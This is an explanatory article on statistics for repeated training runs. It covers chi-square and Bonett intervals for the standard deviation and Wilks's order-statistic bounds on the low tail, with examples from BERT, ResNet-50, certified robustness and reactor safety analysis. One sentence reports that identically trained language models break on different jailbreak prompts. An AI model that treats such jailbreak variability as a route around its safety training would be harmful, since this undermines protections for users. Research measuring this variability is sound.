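# How many training runs it takes to estimate the spread and the low tail of a model's robustness

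## What repeated training runs vary in, and what there is to estimate

Training the same neural network twice, on the same data and with the same settings, produces two different models because the training program draws random numbers. The two usually score almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores can be tens of percentage points apart on data that differ from the training data. Anyone who will rely on a retrained model therefore wants to know how widely such models vary in score and how badly the weaker ones do. They have to estimate this from a limited number of training runs, since each run takes time and money.

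*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) uses *recipe* to mean everything that determines the outcome of training except the random draw: the base model, the data, the procedure and its settings, and the software. Using the same procedure on new data therefore counts as a new recipe. A *run* is one execution of a recipe with a fresh *seed*, the number that starts the random generator, and produces one trained model.

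### Why two runs of one recipe differ

Most training programs start with random weights and shuffle the order of the training examples. Many also alter each example slightly at random, for instance by cropping an image, to get more use from the data. The random seed fixes these choices but not the arithmetic. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, point out that low-level computing libraries typically run nondeterministically for speed. Users can turn off this nondeterminism, but they can't control it with a seed. In one test, it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

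Such a tiny disturbance matters because training amplifies it. The same two researchers changed one weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent and got models that performed substantially differently, as Coakley and Gundersen (2026) recount in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*. In the experiments in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023), the earlier a disturbance came, the more the network's final predictions differed from those of an undisturbed network trained with the same seed.

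The sources of randomness do not simply add up. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss (prediction error) of small language models, with five models for each setting. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. These figures are rough because each comes from only five models, but any one source seems to produce most of the spread, so holding another fixed does little to stabilize the results. Publishing the seed does not help much either because, as Choi and colleagues note, the same seed gives a different model on other hardware or with other library versions.

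### Scores on shifted data

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the training set. Researchers build an out-of-distribution test set to differ from the training data, for example by adding noise to the images, collecting the data with a different instrument, or writing sentences of a kind that is rare in the training text. A *robustness score* is one run's score on such a set, and higher is better.

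The best-known demonstration that this score can vary while ordinary accuracy stays the same is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). The study used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that is tiny by current standards. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned it (trained the finished model further on one task) 100 times on MNLI, a data set in which the task is to judge whether a first sentence implies a second. Every run started from the same BERT weights. Only the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples changed from run to run.

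A model can do well on MNLI by answering "implied" whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. A second test set, HANS, contains cases where this lexical-overlap shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. Guessing would score 0.50 on HANS. The 100 runs scored as follows.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
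|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test data | 0.836 | 0.848 | 0.84 | 0.00 (rounded) |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| HANS, all lexical-overlap cases where the shortcut fails | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Every run failed on the passive sentences, so a single run would have shown this. Repeated runs are useful for rows like the swapped sentences, where the result of a single run could fall almost anywhere.

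*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) explains why identically trained models often have different defects. If the training data simply rewarded the wrong rule, the models should share the same defects. But many different settings of the weights reach the same ordinary test score, and nothing in training favors one over another, so the random choices determine which one a run reaches. The paper's simplest illustration is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate and the length of infection. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, which many pairs of values produce equally well, and two such pairs can forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. McCoy and colleagues offer much the same explanation for BERT, that many solutions satisfy the training procedure equally well.

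Small differences in ordinary accuracy can be a poor guide to which model will stay accurate when the data changes. In a genomics example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors that differed in which of several near-duplicate genetic variants they used. The rank correlation between performance on the original population and on a new one was 0.135, so the original results were almost useless for choosing the predictor that would do best on the new population.

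Models newer than BERT also vary between training runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that language models with the same data and safety training but different pretraining seeds fail on noticeably different prompts. Runs can also fail without a shift in the data. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a hallucination-detection benchmark, 7 of 59 runs scored below the required 0.70, although the mean was 0.75.

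### A recipe as a distribution of scores

A training recipe has a probability distribution over robustness scores rather than a single score, and each run is one draw from that distribution. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) points out that the expected best result rises with the number of runs, so reporting the best model makes a team with more computers look better with the same recipe.

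The number of runs, n, is different from the number of test examples, m, and *Beyond Point Estimates* (2025) warns against confusing them. Testing one model on a million sentences measures that model very precisely, but n is still 1. Scoring one model repeatedly can't replace retraining either. *The FID Lottery* (2026) found that retraining an image generator changed its quality score 3.2 times as much as drawing fresh images from a fixed model did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a ratio of about two in language-model fine-tuning, and it compares a second run to measuring the same object twice to learn how precise the ruler is.

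The distribution also depends on the test set. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) scored the same runs on two test sets by counting the inputs for which small changes provably cannot alter the model's answer. The two scores correlated at 0.966 or more for handwritten digits, but the correlation fell as low as 0.311 for images of frost on Mars. A run that scored unusually well on one set could therefore be ordinary on the other.

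### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

McCoy and colleagues scored each of 100 training runs from 0 to 1 on the swapped sentences. The mean score was 0.19. Most scores were near the low end, but a few were much higher, up to 0.66.

The *standard deviation* (SD) is, roughly, the typical distance of a dot from the mean, whether the dot lies above or below it. Here the SD is 0.17. Some run might well score 0.53, which is two SDs above the mean, but no model can score −0.15, which is two SDs below.

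The *range* is the distance from the leftmost dot to the rightmost. Adding dots can widen it but never narrow it, so it depends on n even when the recipe stays the same, and a range reported without n is hard to interpret. For scores that follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the University of York's *Factors useful in the Construction of Control Charts* gives the expected range as 1.13 SDs for two runs, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten. SAS's *The asymptotic expected value of the range for normal data* gives 5.02 for a hundred. The whole lexical-overlap group has an SD of 0.12, so if its scores were normal, five runs would span about 0.28 on average and a hundred runs about 0.60. The actual hundred spanned 0.50.

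The *p-quantile* is the score that a fraction p of all the runs a recipe could produce would fall below. For example, one run in twenty falls below the 5%-quantile. The 5%-quantile describes rare runs, but unlike the range, it is a fixed property of the recipe, so more runs improve the estimate without changing the quantity being estimated.

The *failure probability* is the fraction of all possible runs that score below the lowest acceptable score (the *bar*). It is written Pr(S < bar), where S is the score of a new run. Finding it reverses the quantile calculation, which starts with the fraction and finds the score. If the failure probability at a bar of 0.70 is 5%, then 0.70 is the 5%-quantile.

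Two recipes can have the same mean and SD but different low tails, as an invented example shows. Half the runs of recipe A score 0.74 and half score 0.86. For recipe B, 90% of runs score 0.82 and 10% score 0.62. Both recipes have a mean of 0.80 and an SD of 0.06, but their 5%-quantiles are 0.74 and 0.62. If a run fails when it scores below 0.70, A never fails and B fails one time in ten. Five runs of B will all score 0.82 with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%, in which case the observed SD and range are both zero.

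Real training runs can vary the way Recipe B's do. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, 59 times on one task. Most runs scored about 0.97, but 12 scored below 0.70, several of them close to chance. Almost no run had a score equal to the mean, which was 0.884.

### Two different 95 percents

The runs at hand are a sample, which may be unrepresentative by chance. A *confidence level* quantifies that risk. *What are confidence intervals?*, from the handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, explains that if people sampled the same population many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The 95% describes the procedure over many uses, not any single interval. An interval may also be one-sided, giving only a lower or an upper limit, which is the useful form for someone worried about bad runs. The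 *error level*, δ, is the accepted chance that the stated limit is wrong, and the confidence level is 1 − δ.

A *tolerance bound* comes with two percentages that are easy to confuse. Engineers write "95/95" when they have 95% confidence that at least 95% of all future runs will score above the bound, for example 0.40. The share of runs describes the training recipe and means that the bound is on the 5% quantile, while the confidence describes the method used to compute the bound.

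If a hundred laboratories each make their own set of runs of the same recipe and compute a 95/95 bound, their bounds will differ. About 95 of the bounds will have at least 95% of the recipe's runs above them. The other five or so will be too high, and the 95/95 guarantee doesn't limit by how much. A laboratory can't tell from its own runs whether its bound is too high.

The share and the confidence are both set at 95% only out of habit. *What is a tolerance interval?*, a help page for the statistics program Minitab, gives 95% as the default for each, but in its example a manufacturer who has measured 30 parts is 95% confident that 99% of all parts are between 5 and 8 millimetres wide. Raising the share from 95% to 99% makes the bound account for rarer runs, while raising the confidence to 99% makes the bound less likely to be wrong for the same share of runs.

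### Four answers to "how many runs?"

Machine-learning researchers typically use three to ten training runs, according to Coakley and Gundersen, which can be enough to show that a spread exists. Some use far more. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier and 30 of another, and they treat a spread on shifted data as evidence that the training recipe does not fully determine the model's behaviour. Reliability engineers ask for dozens of runs because they count the runs that fall short of a required standard and assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. Choi and colleagues apply this counting rule to fine-tuning. Statisticians in industrial quality control can use only a handful if they assume a shape, usually the normal curve. ISO's *Statistical interpretation of data* describes that method and another that assumes only that the distribution is continuous.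 Researchers who report benchmark results and cannot do more runs often use the *bootstrap*, in which they draw new samples, with replacement, from the scores they already have and measure uncertainty by the variation among those samples.

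## A handful of runs is enough to show and roughly measure a spread

If two runs of the same training recipe produce models that clearly differ in how they behave on shifted data, the recipe does not fully determine that behavior, and no number of further runs can change this conclusion. This is the best argument for making only a few runs, and it is correct within its limits.

Many people assume, without noticing, that running a recipe again would return the same score. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* at first ranked recipes by one score each, which makes sense only under that assumption. It later treated reruns with new seeds as the control condition for all its other comparisons, because they show how far scores move when only the seed changes.

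### Showing that a spread exists

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photo collection ImageNet, with identical settings and different seeds. They measured each copy's accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, on ordinary ImageNet photos, on heavily corrupted versions of the same photos, and on ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photos of familiar objects in varied settings. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that starts from pretrained weights.

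| Test photos | ResNet-50, mean | ResNet-50, SD | BiT, mean | BiT, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.759 | 0.001 | 0.862 | 0.001 |
| Pixelated | 0.197 | 0.024 | 0.555 | 0.008 |
| Low contrast | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.462 | 0.019 |
| Motion blur | 0.100 | 0.007 | 0.515 | 0.008 |
| Changed brightness | 0.607 | 0.003 | 0.723 | 0.002 |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 | 0.002 | 0.520 | 0.005 |

The ResNet-50 copies score almost the same on ordinary photos, but their SD is more than 20 times as large on pixelated ones. BiT does better on every test and varies most on low-contrast photos, so the type of photo on which one recipe varies most is a poor guide to where another will. The 30 BiT runs used three methods of setting the initial weights, with ten runs for each, so strictly speaking they belong to three recipes, and their SD includes any differences between the methods.

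A handful of the 50 runs would have been enough to show the spread on pixelated photos. With 50,000 test photos, the random choice of photos moves a score near 0.197 by about 0.002, so it is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.005 between two runs. If the scores follow a normal curve with an SD of 0.024, two runs will differ by more than 0.005 about 88% of the time, and five runs will almost always include such a pair.

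D'Amour and colleagues made only ten runs for each of their medical examples. Ten models that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. A small test set widens the spread by itself, and the new camera supplied only 287 photos against 3,712 in the standard set, but the researchers found that the difference in SD was larger than the set sizes would explain (p = 0.007). The accuracy of ten models that classify skin conditions varied more within some skin types than overall, but for most of those types chance could account for the excess.

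*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) uses even fewer runs. It compares six training seeds of a speech recognition model by word error rate, the percentage of words the model gets wrong. The seeds differed by only 0.04 points on LibriSpeech recordings like those used in training, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. A seed's result on LibriSpeech did not predict its result on Common Voice.

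Agreement between a few runs proves much less than disagreement does. D'Amour and colleagues call their method a "conservative indicator", because retraining with new seeds produces only some of the models that would do equally well on ordinary data. Five runs can also miss a rare failure, as they usually would with recipe B in the earlier example.

A few runs can't answer every question about a spread. D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the ResNet-50 copies that did better on ordinary photos also did better on ObjectNet. Even with 50 runs, the 95% interval for the rank correlation was −0.06 to 0.47, which is consistent with anything from no relation to a moderately strong one.

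### How closely a few runs determine the standard deviation

The observed SD, s, measures the spread among the runs. It comes from squaring each run's distance from the average of the runs, adding the squares, dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root. It estimates σ, the SD over all the runs that the recipe could produce.

If the scores follow a normal curve, (n − 1)s²/σ² has a *chi-square distribution* with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so we know exactly how s varies around σ. This is the distribution of the sum of the squares of n − 1 independent draws from a normal curve with mean 0 and SD 1. The number of draws is one less than the number of runs because the runs' distances from their own average always add up to zero, so the last distance follows from the others.

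For five runs, the chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom lies between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95% of cases:

0.484 ≤ 4s²/σ² ≤ 11.14

Solving for σ gives

s√(4/11.14) ≤ σ ≤ s√(4/0.484)

so the interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the observed SD. SAS's *The UNIVARIATE Procedure* gives the same limits for any n. The last column of the table below gives a one-sided 95% limit, for readers who worry only about a spread larger than the one they saw.

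| Runs | Lower limit for σ | Upper limit for σ | Upper limit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.28 s | 4.42 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.87 s | 2.37 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.83 s | 1.65 s |
| 20 | 0.76 s | 1.46 s | 1.37 s |
| 50 | 0.84 s | 1.25 s | 1.20 s |
| 100 | 0.88 s | 1.16 s | 1.13 s |

Going from three runs to five cuts the upper limit by more than half, while going from 50 to 100 hardly changes it. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) approximates the relative standard error of s, meaning its typical error as a fraction of σ, as 1/√(2(n − 1)). The benchmark repeats each evaluation eight times, which gives 27%. Five runs give 35%, and getting down to 10% takes 51 runs.

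If there had been only five ResNet-50 runs, and their SD on pixelated photos had also been 0.024, the interval for σ would have been 0.014 to 0.069. The actual 50 runs give 0.020 to 0.030. Five runs would not have shown whether the typical deviation was 1.4 points of accuracy or 6.9, and that difference matters to anyone planning for a bad run.

The same five runs would still have supported the paper's main point. On ordinary photos the SD was 0.0011 before rounding, and five runs with that SD would give an interval of 0.0007 to 0.0032. Even the top of that interval is far below 0.014, the bottom of the interval for pixelated photos. On photos with changed brightness the SD was 0.003, and five runs would give an interval of roughly 0.002 to 0.009, which overlaps the one for ordinary photos. Whether a handful of runs is enough to compare two spreads therefore depends on how different the spreads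 are.

Small samples also tend to understate a recipe's spread. In the University of York's table of control-chart factors, the sample standard deviation averages 0.94 times the true value for five runs and 0.89 times for three. If scores are normally distributed, the estimate from five runs is too low in 59% of cases.

Three runs are still common. *Sherpa* (2026), which trains a language model to teach, scores each run by how accurately a student answers test questions afterwards. Over three seeds, the SD was 1.6 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and 2.6 on unfamiliar ones. Three runs are too few to tell whether moving to unfamiliar tasks changed the spread, because the interval is 0.8 to 10 points for the first SD and 1.4 to 16 for the second.

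### Why ranges from different numbers of runs cannot be compared

Researchers often give the best and worst scores in place of an SD, or alongside it. The difference between them is easy to grasp, but its expected size depends on the number of runs. SAS's *D2 Function* gives the expected range of n normal scores, measured in SDs, as

expected range = ∫ [1 − Φ(x)ⁿ − (1 − Φ(x))ⁿ] dx

where Φ(x) is the share of scores below x. The formula is simpler than it looks. A point x lies inside the observed range unless all n runs score below it or all n score above it. The bracket is the probability that neither happens, and adding up this probability over every x gives the average length of the range. More runs make it less likely that all of them land on one side of a given point, so points farther from the center come to lie inside the range.

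The formula gives the 2.33, 3.08 and 5.02 SDs quoted earlier for five, ten and a hundred runs. *Expressions for the First Two Moments of the Range* (2025) plots the tabulated values and finds that they rise with the logarithm of n, so the range keeps growing as runs are added, but more and more slowly. Two equally variable recipes can therefore show a range of 0.06 over five runs and 0.13 over a hundred.

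Dividing a range by its expected size in SDs gives a rough estimate of the SD, which can be compared across different n. For six runs the divisor is 2.53, so the 8.57-point range on Common Voice suggests an SD of about 3.4 points if the scores are roughly normal.

For five runs, this range-based estimate is hardly worse than the SD, with a typical error of 37% against 36%. For a hundred runs, its error is 12% against the SD's 7%, because the range uses only two of the scores. Factories have long used ranges anyway, since a machine operator can work one out by subtraction. That reason doesn't apply to anyone who has the individual scores and a computer.

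### What an occasional collapse does to the interval

All the limits above assume a normal curve. Minitab's *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test* calls the chi-square method "extremely sensitive" to this assumption and warns that when the data aren't normal, larger samples make the inaccuracy worse.

The explanation lies in how much s² varies from one set of runs to another. *A few properties of sample variance* (2018) gives its variance for independent scores from any distribution:

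Var(s²) = μ₄/n − (n − 3)σ⁴/(n(n − 1))

Here μ₄ is the average fourth power of a score's distance from the mean. The fourth power gives great weight to extreme scores. Statisticians express it as *excess kurtosis*, κ = μ₄/σ⁴ − 3, which is zero for a normal curve and large when a few extreme scores account for most of the variance. Substituting (κ + 3)σ⁴ for μ₄ and simplifying gives

Var(s²) = σ⁴[2/(n − 1) + κ/n]

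The chi-square interval accounts for only the first term. Both terms shrink at about the same rate as n grows, so extra runs never make the second negligible relative to the first. With many runs, s² varies about √(1 + κ/2) times as much as the interval assumes. More runs narrow the interval without correcting that factor, so it remains too narrow.

Suppose a recipe scores 0.80 in 95% of runs and collapses to 0.50 in the other 5%. The true SD is then 0.065. For scores with only two values, κ = (1 − 6pq)/(pq), where p is the share of collapses and q = 1 − p. With p = 0.05, κ is about 15, so s² varies almost three times as much as the interval assumes.

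With five runs, the interval never contains the true SD. In 77% of cases no run collapses, so the observed SD and both limits are zero. If one run collapses, s is 0.134 and the interval goes from 0.080 to 0.386, entirely above the true value. Two or three collapses raise s to 0.164, four bring it back to 0.134, and five bring it back to zero. The same calculation for larger n gives the following.

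| Runs | Chance that none collapses | How often the "95%" interval contains the true SD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 0% |
| 10 | 60% | 32% |
| 20 | 36% | 38% |
| 50 | 8% | 48% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 51% |

A few runs can mislead even when kurtosis is low. If the same recipe collapsed in 20% of runs, roughly the rate that Choi and colleagues saw when fine-tuning RoBERTa-large, κ would be only 0.25 and the correction would almost vanish. Five runs would still have a 33% chance of containing no collapse and showing no spread. The formula describes how much s² varies, but with so few runs it is a poor guide to what any one set of runs will look like.

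Several methods try to repair the interval by estimating the kurtosis from the data. Minitab's software uses one that the statistician Douglas Bonett published in 2006. It works with the logarithm of s², which is closer to normal than s² itself, and its margin of error grows with the estimated kurtosis. The limits for σ² are

c·s²·exp(± c·z·se), with se = √((γ − (n − 3)/n)/(n − 1)) and c = n/(n − z)

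where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and γ is the estimated kurtosis before subtracting 3. Bonett measures γ around a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores so that an outlier cannot pull the center toward itself and hide. For ten runs with an estimated excess kurtosis of zero, the interval for σ runs from 0.60 to 2.07 times s, slightly wider than the chi-square interval. If the estimate is 5, it runs from 0.37 to 3.34 times s.

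Niwitpong and Kirdwichai's *Adjusted Bonett Confidence Interval for Standard Deviation of Non-normal Distributions* describes Bonett's interval as nearly exact for normal data and, in small samples, for moderately non-normal data. Minitab's simulations support this but also show that the interval is less reliable for heavy-tailed data. For normal data, intervals from ten observations contained the true variance 96% of the time. When one observation in ten came from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation, giving an excess kurtosis of 5.3, the intervals contained the true variance 92% of the time with ten observations, 86% with 20 and 89% with 100. Minitab recommends at least 20 observations for light or normal tails, 80 for moderately heavy tails and 200 for heavy ones.

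The weakness of Bonett's interval is that the kurtosis has to be estimated from the same few runs. Burch's *Estimating kurtosis and confidence intervals for the variance under nonnormality* finds that the choice of kurtosis estimator directly affects how well the interval performs. In the invented recipe with 5% collapses, 60% of all ten-run samples contain no collapse. Bonett's interval then has zero width, just like the chi-square interval, because ten identical scores show no sign of the heavy tail. Someone who suspects rare collapses therefore needs more runs or knowledge from outside the runs, not just a better formula for the SD.

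### Ten networks with nearly equal accuracy

One of the most striking reported spreads comes from only ten runs per task. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao trained ten small networks to recognize handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of Mars. For each network, they counted how many of 100 test images a verification program could prove robust, meaning that no change up to a given size would alter the network's answer. Because such proofs are slow, and they allowed up to five minutes for each, they used only ten seeds, which they judged enough to show their point.

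The table gives the mean and SD of the percentage of images certified, with the chi-square interval for ten runs applied to each SD.

| Task | Size of change allowed | Mean | SD | 95% interval for the SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 | 15.3 to 40.7 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 19.9 to 52.8 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 | 14.1 to 37.4 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 11.0 |
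| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 to 8.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 | 4.1 to 10.8 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 | 4.3 to 11.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 | 4.1 to 11.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 | 8.1 to 21.5 |

The digit networks' ordinary accuracy had an SD of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao calculate that the SD in certified robustness was 360 to 500 times as large. The ratio is this large partly because they stopped training each digit network once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which almost guarantees similar accuracies. The small SD in accuracy helps show that equally accurate networks can differ in robustness, but it does not measure how much accuracy would vary if every network trained for the same length of time.

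The spread in robustness is very large. The SD for digits at the middle setting was 28.9, the same as for a score equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best and worst networks were 83 points apart. Le and Cao compare this with a gap of 0.5 points in ordinary accuracy that Picard (2021) found over 50 seeds of another network. Since 50 runs should produce a wider range than ten, the raw gaps understate the contrast. If scores are normally distributed, the expected range is 3.08 SDs for ten runs and 4.50 for 50, which gives SDs of about 27 points for robustness and 0.11 for ordinary accuracy.

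The normal assumption fails for that middle setting. The interval's upper limit is 52.8, but percentages cannot have an SD above 50, which occurs only when half the scores are 0 and half are 100. The lower limit is less doubtful, because scores spread widely between fixed ends usually have negative excess kurtosis (κ), and s² then varies less than the chi-square method assumes. If all scores between 0 and 100 were equally likely, for example, κ would be −1.2 and the interval would be too wide.

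Le and Cao also tested whether the spread is larger than published improvements. They collected 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The two largest improvements were 9.85 and 8.5 points. Their test uses the same chi-square distribution as the interval. If the true SD for digits were 9.85, then 9s²/9.85² would average 9 over many sets of ten runs. With s = 28.9 it is 77.5, and the probability of a value at least that high is about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. For Mars frost, where the SD was 11.8, the test gave p = 0.046 against 8.5 and p = 0.17 against 9.85.

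In both cases they tested the largest SD they found, out of three settings for digits and six for frost. Picking the largest of several estimates makes the p-value smaller than it should be. This hardly affects the digits result, because even the smallest of the three SDs, 20.5, gives a p-value of about 0.00001 against 9.85, but it greatly weakens the Mars frost result. The other five frost SDs lie between 4.9 and 6.3, all below both published improvements, and a p-value of 0.046 for the largest of six is weak evidence that the frost networks vary by more than 8.5 points.

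## Bounding the low tail by counting runs, with no assumption about shape

The standard deviation is a poor guide to the worst runs of a recipe that occasionally collapses. If those runs are the main concern, one can use the lowest scores directly or count the runs that fall below a threshold. Both methods need more runs, but they use only the order of the scores, so they work the same way whether the scores are normally distributed, form two clusters or include rare collapses.

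### Why the worst run can serve as a floor

Choose a small fraction p, for example 5%, and let q stand for the recipe's p-quantile. Nobody knows q, but by definition a new run scores above it with probability 1 − p, here 95%. Runs with fresh seeds are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

Pr(all n runs score above q) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose someone reports the worst of the n runs as a lower bound on q. The bound is wrong only if the worst run lies above q, which requires all n runs to lie above it. In every other case at least one run has landed at or below q, so the worst run has too. The bound therefore holds with confidence 1 − δ whenever (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

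n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With p = δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 58.4, so a 95/95 bound takes 59 runs.

The argument depends only on the share of runs above q, which is 1 − p for any continuous distribution, whatever its shape. Accuracies on a test set of 500 examples move in steps of 0.002, so some runs may equal q exactly, but these ties only lower the chance of error.

| Quantile to bound | Runs for 90% confidence | Runs for 95% confidence | Runs for 99% confidence |
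|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (the median) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 25% | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so 95% confidence takes about 3/p runs. Moving from the 5%-quantile to the 1%-quantile therefore takes five times as many runs, while moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes only about 1.5 times as many.

*Beyond Point Estimates* lists the same minimum numbers of runs for intervals that also have an upper limit, except at the median, where the second limit requires one more run. It concludes that with 20 runs or fewer, only quantiles near the middle of the distribution can be estimated reliably. It also shows why the exact calculation is preferable to the usual normal approximation. An interval around the 5%-quantile needs 59 runs with the exact method and 110 with the approximation.

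Choi and colleagues published the scores from all 59 runs of a recipe that fine-tunes BERT-base to detect hallucinated answers. The test data were not shifted, but the calculation is the same for shifted data. The median was 0.97, and the five lowest scores were 0.798, 0.860, 0.898, 0.902 and 0.920. With 59 runs, we can be 95% confident that at least 95% of this recipe's runs score 0.798 or more. A smaller study would probably have made the recipe look better. In a random sample of five of the 59 scores, the lowest would be 0.920 or higher 69% of the time.

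### What five runs can support

The worst of five runs falls below the 5% quantile with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If we claim that 95% of future runs will do at least as well, we will be wrong 77% of the time.

It is still a floor for something. Setting (1 − p)⁵ = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45

so at 95% confidence the worst of five runs is a lower bound on the 45%-quantile and on nothing lower. That is barely below the median. The guarantee is that at least 55% of future runs will do as well as the worst of the five, which is little comfort to anyone worried about one run in twenty.

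Suppose all five runs meet the robustness threshold. A recipe that fails 45% of the time would still produce five passing runs in a row about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. At 95% confidence, five passing runs therefore show only that the failure probability is at most 45%. At 90% confidence the limit is 37%, the figure that Choi and colleagues give.

Pál and Makai (2002), in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, describe a Bayesian calculation that gives almost the same answer. It starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely. When all runs are clean, its only effect is to replace n with n + 1. The 95% upper bound on the failure probability after five clean runs is then 39%, and a 95/95 statement takes 58 runs instead of 59.

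The worst of five runs is weak evidence of how low a model's robustness can fall. If a sixth run comes from the same distribution, each of the six is equally likely to be the worst, so the sixth has a 1/6 chance of scoring below all five earlier runs.

The 1/6 is consistent with the 45% because it is an average over all the sets of five runs that a recipe could produce. In half of those sets, fewer than 13% of future runs would fall below the worst of the five, but in one set in twenty, more than 45% would. Someone with a single set of five runs can't tell whether it is one of the unlucky ones, so a cautious limit has to allow for that possibility.

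| Runs | Chance that the worst is below the 5%-quantile | Highest failure probability compatible with no failures (95% confidence) | Chance that the next run is worse than all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% | 25% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% | 17% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 9% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% | 5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% | 2% |

Ten runs are better, but they can still miss a serious problem. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. When they trained DQN, a standard algorithm, on PuddleWorld, a small simulated navigation task, about 5% of the runs did very badly. All ten runs in their example did well, which happens about 60% of the time at that failure rate, so the results overstated average performance and understated the variation. They found about 20 runs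 sufficient to reflect the variation in this case, but that isn't a general rule, since even 30 runs would miss a 5% failure mode 21% of the time.

### From Wilks to reactor safety

The statistician Samuel Wilks published the argument in 1941 in *Determination of Sample Sizes for Setting Tolerance Limits*. Reliability engineers use the same sample sizes in success-run testing, where they test a fixed number of items and accept the design if none fails. The formula's most closely studied use is in nuclear safety, where it is named after Wilks.

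Reactor engineers use computer programs to simulate accidents such as the loss of cooling water. The program is deterministic, but many of its inputs are uncertain, so the engineers run it many times with randomly drawn inputs. One result they check is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, limits this temperature to 2200 °F, about 1200 °C. In September 1988 the NRC amended its rules to let operators use realistic simulations with an uncertainty estimate instead of deliberately pessimistic ones. *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives the resulting requirement as a probability of at least 95%, at a stated confidence, that the cladding stays below 1200 °C.

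Wilks's formula gives the number of simulations needed to meet this requirement. The engineer runs 59 simulations and takes the highest temperature as an upper bound, because high temperatures are the dangerous ones. Porter, in *Wilks’ formula applied to computational tools*, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation.

Critics object that the bound varies too much from one set of runs to the next. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, tested it on an invented distribution with a long upper tail and a known 95% point of 27.7. They drew 1,000 sets of 58 values (one fewer than the usual 59) and took the highest value in each. The guarantee held: 949 of the 1,000 maxima were above 27.7, almost exactly the expected number. But the maxima ranged from 22.6 to 132.3. A separate reference set, drawn before the others,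 had a maximum of 45, which 224 of the 1,000 later maxima exceeded.

They explain the 224 with a symmetry argument like the one behind the 1/6. Whatever the distribution, every set's maximum is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking. If n further sets follow the first, the chance that at least k of them have a more extreme maximum is 1 − k/(n + 1). With 1,000 further sets, the chance that at least 500 have a more extreme maximum than the first is about one half. Likewise, if two teams each make 59 runs of the same training recipe, each team is equally likely to have the lower worst run.

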